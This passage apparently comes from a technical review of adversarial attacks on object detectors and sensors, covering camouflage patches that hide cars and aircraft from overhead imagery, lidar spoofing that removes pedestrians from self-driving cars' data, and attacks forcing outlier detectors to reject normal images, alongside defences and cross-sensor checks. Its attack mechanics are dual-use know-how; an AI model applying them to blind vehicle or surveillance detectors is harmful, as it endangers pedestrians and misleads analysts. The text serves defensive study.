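If a car normally scores 0.9, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses it when the car's score falls to 51% of normal (0.46) but still detects it at 75% (0.68).

The pattern worked almost equally well in sun and shade on the grey car in the street, and slightly better in shade on the white car. The roof pattern was less effective from 60 metres than from 40, but the camera, scene and pattern also differed. Du and colleagues tested bad weather only in digital simulations. With simulated rain, snow, fog and changes in brightness, the roof pattern reduced scores on the side street by 62% instead of 71%. Including these effects when optimising the pattern made it less effective,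 even in simulated bad weather.

The real-world test had no printed random pattern for comparison. In the digital tests without simulated weather, random patterns lowered scores by 22% to 51%, so part of the real-world drop may come from covering the roof. The results are also weak evidence about satellites, although the paper presents them as a threat to satellite analysis. In a satellite image with pixels 30 centimetres wide, the roof pattern would cover about four pixels by three and the strips would be narrower than one pixel, so most of the detail would be lost. Simpler patterns might survive better. In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) attacked aircraft detectors with small squares of plain colour and reported that these also worked under real imaging conditions.

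### Digital patches on aircraft

Aircraft are larger than cars, which leaves more room for a pattern. Adhikari and colleagues added patterns digitally to aircraft in images from Google Earth and satellites, and compared each one with random noise of the same size. The size is given as a share of the box around the aircraft, and the last two columns show the detector's average precision (AP):

| Pattern | Size | AP with noise | AP with pattern |
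|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The large pattern hid nearly every aircraft, but noise of the same size halved the AP on its own. The small pattern is more impressive because noise of its size had little effect, so the design accounts for 56 points of the drop. On an aircraft 30 metres long with a 30-metre wingspan, the small pattern would be a sheet 3 metres square, or 10 by 10 pixels in the satellite image described above. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed version to work about as well, but didn't test one.

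The evidence on patterns beside the target is mixed. Adhikari and colleagues found them weak. Du and colleagues' strips beat the roof pattern in digital tests but did worse in street tests. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports success with patches outside the target, including in scaled-down physical tests. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that strips on the ground are sensitive to small placement errors and changes in viewpoint, while a roof pattern moves with the car.

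### Printed patches that failed

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial patches were effective digitally but not when printed. They fixed printed patches 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep, placed others on the ground, and had a drone follow the Jeep through the Californian desert, mostly at a height of 400 feet (about 120 metres). In 22 videos, they found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. One digital patch reduced a car detector's average precision from 0.45 to zero, while a random pattern reduced it to 0.27.

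Scale is the most likely explanation. One pattern was 160 pixels wide in satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, or 48 metres on the ground. The printed copy was 40 times smaller. In a digital test, shrinking the pattern to just 89.5% of its original size made it useless.

This is compatible with the results of Du and colleagues, who matched the size of their patterns to the scene and optimised them on photographs from the same spot. Hartnett and colleagues used images from elsewhere and, with one exception, kept the size fixed. Their attack also worked differently, by creating false objects inside the pattern to draw the detector away from real ones. The two studies suggest that a printed pattern can work if the attacker can prepare for a particular detector, place and height, but may otherwise fail completely.

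Shrestha, Mahima and Perera reported another failure in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (September 2026). They put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to heights of 21 to 49 metres. They compared 21 pairs of photographs, with and without a decal, and the decal never hid the vehicle. If a decal works with probability p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 13.3%. The test therefore makes a high success rate unlikely but can't rule out a rate of one in ten. The 13.3% limit may itself be too low, because the 21 pairs showed only seven different poses.

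Woo and Lee's physical results are the figures that Du and colleagues had already published. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as further evidence that printed patches do worse than digital ones, but the results don't count as a separate test.

### Robust training and patch detection

A camera operator at one site may have only a few hundred labelled images, too few for most robust training. Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on Du and colleagues' side-street images and found it highly unstable. Their method, ARMOR, blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes during training and puts patches of random pixels on the cars. This encourages the detector to rely on the car itself and to detect it despite a patch. A final stage uses the full images so that the detector doesn't learn to treat every area that isn't black as a car.

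The table shows the average confidence for cars in 63 test images:

| Pattern on the roof | Ordinary training on the site's images | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Made for the original detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Made with knowledge of the defence | 0.14 | 0.62 |

The strongest of several further attacks reduced ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold of 0.5, so an attacker who knows the defence could still hide some cars. With a printed pattern on a real car, average confidence was 0.38 for ordinary training and 0.75 for ARMOR. On moving toy cars without a pattern, motion blur lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary training.

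Another approach is to look for the patch instead of the vehicle. Van Etten (2022) tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* by overlaying ten patterns from the papers by Thys and colleagues and Adhikari and colleagues on 1,667 image tiles from RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. Van Etten's shorter account, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, adds that the patterns varied randomly in size and position. A detector trained on these tiles found the patterns in 1,029 test images with an F1 of 0.999, or about two errors for every 1,000 patterns it found.

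The test images contained the same ten patterns as the training images, so this result doesn't show how well the detector would find new ones. A second experiment in the 2022 paper tested this. Van Etten made 24 patterns to hide vehicles in drone images, trained a patch detector on ten, and tested it on all 24. The average F1 was 0.75 for the ten familiar patterns and 0.64 for the 14 new ones. F1 was between 0.42 and 0.89 for twelve of the new patterns, but only 0.13 and 0.12 for the other two, which were black and white. One of those two hid vehicles better than any other pattern, reducing the vehicle detector's F1 from 0.55 to 0.25.

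A patch detector can therefore recognise some patterns it hasn't seen, particularly if they resemble those in its training set. The result may overstate this ability, because all 24 patterns came from the same software. Patches in a different style may go undetected, and Van Etten didn't test patterns designed to evade the patch detector. Still, running one alongside the vehicle detector would alert an operator to some patches that hide vehicles, so the operator could check those images.

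### Tyres on Russian aircraft

Satellite images from August 2023 showed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels Air Base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. Some observers thought the tyres were shields, according to Business Insider, while others thought they were meant to confuse missiles that recognise a target by comparing images. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported the second explanation. The Defense Post quotes Moore as saying that with tyres on the wings, many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

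The claim is plausible, since random noise covering 4% of the box halved the AP of Adhikari and colleagues' aircraft detector. But a senior official's statement isn't a test result, and it remains unproved that the tyres have made any missile miss. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats the remarks as confirmation of Russia's purpose, whereas SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has never explained the tyres. Moore was also talking about missiles, so the remarks don't show that tyres have hidden an aircraft from software that analyses satellite images. People had no trouble recognising the bomber in those images.

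### Checks that use more than one image

In the car park example, the analyst needs a separate estimate of r. Suppose a radar satellite passes over at about the same time, and its software finds 320 of the 400 vehicles. The camera software has found 300, not counting false alarms. If the patches don't affect the radar, about 240 vehicles will appear on both lists. The camera has then found 240 of the radar's 320 vehicles, or 75% instead of the expected 90%, which reveals the problem. The two lists also give an estimate of the total:

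N ≈ 300 × 320 / 240 = 400

Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, can also estimate the number of vehicles from two sensors' lists of detections. It requires matching individual vehicles between the lists, and the estimate is too low if both sensors tend to miss the same ones, such as vehicles under trees.

Radar is a good second sensor in principle because it records reflected radio waves instead of colours, so a thin printed sheet should hardly affect it. It also works at night and through cloud. The expectation about printed sheets rests on physics and was not tested in the patch studies described above, which used ordinary photographs. Radar also has weaknesses. For example, metal reflectors can create false echoes.

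Infrared and other spectral bands may help for a similar reason. Adhikari and colleagues found that a less colourful pattern was much weaker, which suggests that a sensor that doesn't record those colours would be harder to fool. But infrared software can still be attacked. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf changed each pixel of ground-level infrared video by at most 8/255. Detection performance fell by a median of more than 95%, even at distances they hadn't used to create the attack. However, the attack requires access to the video data, which someone with a printed sheet doesn't have.

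Repeated passes help most if the conditions change, because the same pattern seen from the same angle will probably fool the same detector again. Looking from the side may help. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, their pattern fooled a model that labels every pixel 29% of the time from within 10 degrees of directly overhead, 1% of the time at 50 to 60 degrees, and never at larger angles. Woo and Lee propose checking video for unusual changes between frames, but haven't tested the idea.

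People can also examine a random sample of the images the software marked as empty. If 1% of those images contain a missed aircraft, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one image in 10,000 does, the chance falls to 3%. An analyst who is worried about particular aircraft should therefore check the important airfields every time instead.

Random samples are better suited to correcting counts. Suppose reviewers mark all 200 vehicles in a random set of images from the car park, and the software has found 150 of them. Then r = 0.75, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the estimated true total ranges from roughly 370 to 435 vehicles.

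## Filters that discard the real object

Sensors and software routinely discard data that seem unreliable, and an attacker who knows the rule can cause data from real objects to be discarded before any model processes them. The clearest example comes from lidar, a sensor that measures distances by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. Many self-driving cars use the resulting cloud of points to locate people and other vehicles.

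### How a lidar loses a pedestrian

Lidar readings from very close to the sensor are inaccurate, and some are stray reflections from rain or the car's own roof. Most lidars therefore discard every point closer than a minimum distance, usually between a few centimetres and a metre. The software that reads the sensor often applies a similar filter, and the driving software may apply another.

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, used these filters to remove obstacles. By default, many lidars keep only the strongest echo of each pulse, because strong echoes usually come from nearby objects, which matter most. The attacker aims invisible laser light at the sensor to imitate strong echoes from just in front of it. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 metres away and the filter removes everything within half a metre:

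| Step | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Echoes reaching the sensor | 10 m | 10 m, and a stronger false one at 0.3 m |
| The sensor keeps the strongest | 10 m | 0.3 m |
| The filter removes points within 0.5 m | 10 m | nothing left |

The false echo displaces the true one, and the filter then deletes the false one. Both steps work as designed. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model that detects obstacles. Recording two echoes per pulse didn't prevent the attack on the lidar that Cao and colleagues tested. Switching off the software filters wouldn't prevent it either, because users usually can't change the filter inside the sensor.

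Cao and colleagues cleared the points from a sector about 45 degrees wide indoors, then simulated the attack on recorded street scenes with 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles. Removing all of an obstacle's points took a sector of about 8 degrees for a pedestrian and 24 degrees for a vehicle. But in Baidu's driving software, Apollo, average detection confidence fell below the threshold at only 3 degrees for pedestrians and 15 degrees for vehicles.

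In an outdoor test, the attack made a pedestrian walking in front of a stationary car disappear completely from the lidar data. The researchers also drove a car towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time.

To see how a car would react, they ran Apollo in a driving simulator at up to 32 km/h. Without the attack, the car stopped more than 10 metres before the obstacle. With it, the car sped up and could hit the obstacle even when the attack covered it for only 40% of the journey. A car travelling at speed v that can brake at a rate a can't stop in time if the obstacle reappears at a distance

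d < v² / (2a)

A vehicle travelling at 32 km/h (8.9 m/s) and braking at 6 m/s² stops in 6.6 metres. The simulation assumed that the attack removed every point in the chosen sector, which the real attack didn't always do.

### Safeguards that also dropped the obstacle

Many self-driving systems combine lidar with cameras, which this attack doesn't affect. Cao and colleagues tested three such systems on the same 200 obstacles:

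| System | Pedestrians found: no attack | Pedestrians found: 4° removed | Vehicles found: no attack | Vehicles found: 24° removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 4% | 72% | 6% |
| AVOD | 80% | 4% | 82% | 8% |
| Autoware | 63% | 4% | 44% | 0% |

Autoware, an open-source driving system, confirmed an obstacle only if the camera's detection and the lidar's overlapped by at least half. If the lidar detected nothing, Autoware discarded even a pedestrian the camera had found. For the other two systems, a detection counted only if the three-dimensional box was in nearly the right place, so some of their misses may be objects they found but boxed inaccurately.

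CARLO, a 2020 defence against fake objects, made the attack slightly easier. It checks whether a detection's points fit the way a solid object blocks laser light, and discards the detection if they don't. When the attack left a few of an obstacle's points, the PointPillars object detector could sometimes still find the obstacle, but CARLO then classified it as fake and discarded it. This shrank the sector needed to hide a pedestrian from 3.3 to 2.7 degrees, and the sector for a vehicle from 8.8 to 8.0 degrees.

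Cao and colleagues proposed two defences. The first looks for "shadows", the empty areas behind objects that block the laser, and raises an alarm if a shadow has no matching detected object. It caught 91.2% of attacks but also raised an alarm in 17.5% of normal scenes.

The second method looks for a gap of more than one degree with no points. It detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded from the real sensor, with false alarms in only 0.02% of 7,480 normal street scenes. For a lidar that makes ten scans a second, that rate would mean about seven false alarms an hour. The method can't detect attacks that add or move points instead of leaving a gap.

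### Newer lidars, newer attacks

The original attack has to predict when the sensor will fire. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars and found that the attack no longer works on newer models, which vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern. One model also had no minimum-distance filter to exploit.

These features didn't end removal attacks. Sato and colleagues developed another attack that floods the sensor with false pulses, which scatters an object's points at random or pushes them out of range. The attack needs neither precise timing nor a near-range filter, and it could remove enough points to hide five cars.

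*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, tested the flooding attack on a human-driven car travelling at up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian beside the lane at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance.

A version of the attack for lidars with patterned pulses succeeded every time at distances beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres it succeeded 50% of the time, but the software missed the pedestrian 51% of the time even without an attack, so the test shows no clear effect at that range.

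The team also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware. It normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the car at about 5 km/h. The vehicle detected obstacles with an older lidar, so the crash doesn't show what would happen to a commercial robotaxi with several kinds of sensor. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, a removal attack can end in a collision only if it continues without much interruption at close range and the lidar data outweighs the data from the other sensors.

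*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that mirrors can remove objects from lidar data and add false ones, so attackers may not need a laser.

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated removal attacks on nine more recent object detectors. When the attack removed every point in a 20-degree sector, the detectors missed the target 94% to 100% of the time. One that also used a camera missed it every time. With a 60-degree sector, the simulation left about 10% of the points in place, and the miss rates fell to between 50% and 77%. In both tests, a box counted as a miss unless it overlapped the target's true position by at least 0.7, a strict standard.

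Detectors that used several past scans did better, but they still relied mostly on the latest one. When one detector used four scans, attacking only the latest raised its miss rate from zero to about 47%, even though the car was visible in the previous three. Zhang and colleagues added a memory that compares each new scan with the system's prediction of it. This reduced one detector's miss rate from 86.8% to 82.3% with the 60-degree sector but made almost no difference with the 20-degree one.

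### Making a normal image look like an outlier

An attacker can similarly alter a normal photograph until an image outlier detector rejects it, which helps someone who wants an object left out of an analysis. Most attacks described so far instead make an adversarial image look normal.

An attacker can also make the Mahalanobis detector from the earlier example, which rejects images with a distance D above 6, reject a normal image. A normal cat image with features (1, 0) has a D of 2.8. Changing each feature by 0.3, to (1.3, −0.3), raises D to 6.7, so the detector rejects the image. The detector rejects any sufficiently unusual combination of features, so the attacker doesn't have to imitate another class.

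Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, measured both directions. Their detectors had to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from eight unrelated collections, and PGD could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The table gives the AUROC, for which guessing scores 50%:

| Detector | No attack | Normal images altered | Outliers altered | Both altered |
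|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Transformer, highest class probability | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| ALOE, highest class probability | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The Mahalanobis detector was nearly perfect without an attack. After the attack on normal images, it rated them as more unusual than real outliers about 86% of the time. Forcing a false rejection was easier than hiding an outlier for this detector, but harder for the detector based on class probability.

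Training against one kind of attack may give little protection against the other. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, ATOM, a defence trained to recognise altered outliers, had an AUROC of 72.8% against altered outliers but only 8.9% against altered normal images.

ALOE trains on altered images of both inliers and outliers. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced ALOE, argued that mistakes in either direction can have severe consequences. But according to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, the paper's CIFAR-10 tests used a perturbation budget of only 1/255, and ALOE did much worse at 8/255.

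ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method. It takes features from an adversarially trained network and trains a second network to separate normal images from outliers. Training uses PGD attacks on both kinds of real image, while a third network generates additional artificial outliers. ATD kept the highest scores even though its designers attacked it for 100 steps and the other detectors for ten. But the results include no adaptive attacks by other researchers, and AUROC doesn't measure how many normal images an attacker could force the detector to reject at a working threshold.

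Classifiers trained with a reject option can have the same problem, as Chen and colleagues' tests of faded labels showed.

### What a 5% false positive rate removes

Even without an attack of this kind, most rejected images are usually genuine, because attacks are rare. Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 images contains 100 attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%:

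| | Images | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Genuine images | 999,900 | 49,995 | 949,905 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,085 | 949,915 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 rejected images, or 0.18%, are attacks. If nobody reviews the rejects, the analysis loses 49,995 genuine images, about 555 for every attack the detector stops.

Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, they would make up only 0.2% of the rejects. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share to about 8%. For half of the rejects to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, far below the 1% to 5% at which researchers usually test detectors.

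Outlier detectors reject what is unusual, so they are more likely to discard genuine images of rare vehicles, odd camera angles and bad weather than images of ordinary scenes. These unusual images may be the ones the analyst most wants to find. An analyst could scale up the counts to correct for images rejected at random, but this would not correct for the uneven loss.

### What should happen after a rejection

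Stopping is often the safest response for a vehicle, because missing data doesn't mean the road is empty. Sato and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars check whether their sensors are working and have a plan for when they aren't. They suggest that even slowing down would probably help, though they consider the right response an open problem. The random points left by the flooding attack should be easy to recognise. But if every alarm stops the car, an attacker can stop it at will. In Sato and colleagues' tests, a false wall in the lidar data kept the vehicle stopped for as long as the attack continued.

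Having a person review the rejects works if there are few enough. At ten seconds each, the 50,085 images above would take 139 hours to review. An operator without that much time could review all the images from important places and a random sample of the rest.

Falling back on a sensor that the attack doesn't affect can work well. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) studied false lidar data that mislead a vehicle about its own position. Its defence compares the lidar with motion sensors inside the vehicle, which laser light can't reach, and uses those sensors to limit the error.

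For obstacles, the result depends on how the system combines its sensors. Suppose a camera and a lidar each find 95% of pedestrians and each report a nonexistent one in 1% of empty scenes, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Pedestrians found | Pedestrians found when an attack blinds the lidar | False reports in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 90.25% | 0% | 0.01% |
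| Either sensor is enough | 99.75% | 95% | 1.99% |

Requiring agreement prevents false reports but lets an attacker hide a pedestrian by blinding one sensor. The second rule avoids this but produces about 200 times as many false reports. Zhang and colleagues found a similar conflict among their nine lidar detectors, where those that handled missing points better tended to be easier to fool with false ones. When its sensors disagree, a car could also slow down until the next few scans resolve the disagreement.

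Dropping an item is acceptable when no single item matters, such as when software picks a few clear photographs from thousands. It is a poor choice for counting objects or searching for a rare one, because the user gets no sign that an object was lost.

Operators can limit the damage by keeping every rejected image with its score, place and time, and regularly examining a random sample. As with overhead images, a sample can correct a count but is a poor way to find something rare. A sample of 300 rejects would have only a 42% chance of containing any of the 90 attacks.

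A log also has to record the data before it is filtered, because no one can later review nearby points that a lidar has deleted internally. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that a flooding attack turns the point cloud into almost pure noise, from which software can't recover the scene. It proposes working instead from the full waveform, the record of returning light that the sensor uses to calculate its points.

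Overall rejection rates can hide a local problem. Suppose 1,000 of the million images show one airfield, and an attacker alters half of them so that the detector rejects them:

| | Normally rejected | Rejected during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| This airfield | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 525 of 1,000 (52.5%) |
| All images | 50,085 (5.01%) | 50,560 (5.06%) |

The overall rejection rate barely moves, but the airfield's rises more than tenfold. Comparing rates by place and date would reveal the change, but fog or a new camera could cause a similar one, so someone would still have to look at the images. Checks against other dates and sensors, like those for overhead images, can help find the cause. Comparing rates by type of object is harder because the software may mislabel rejected images, so a person first has to label a sample of both accepted and rejected images.
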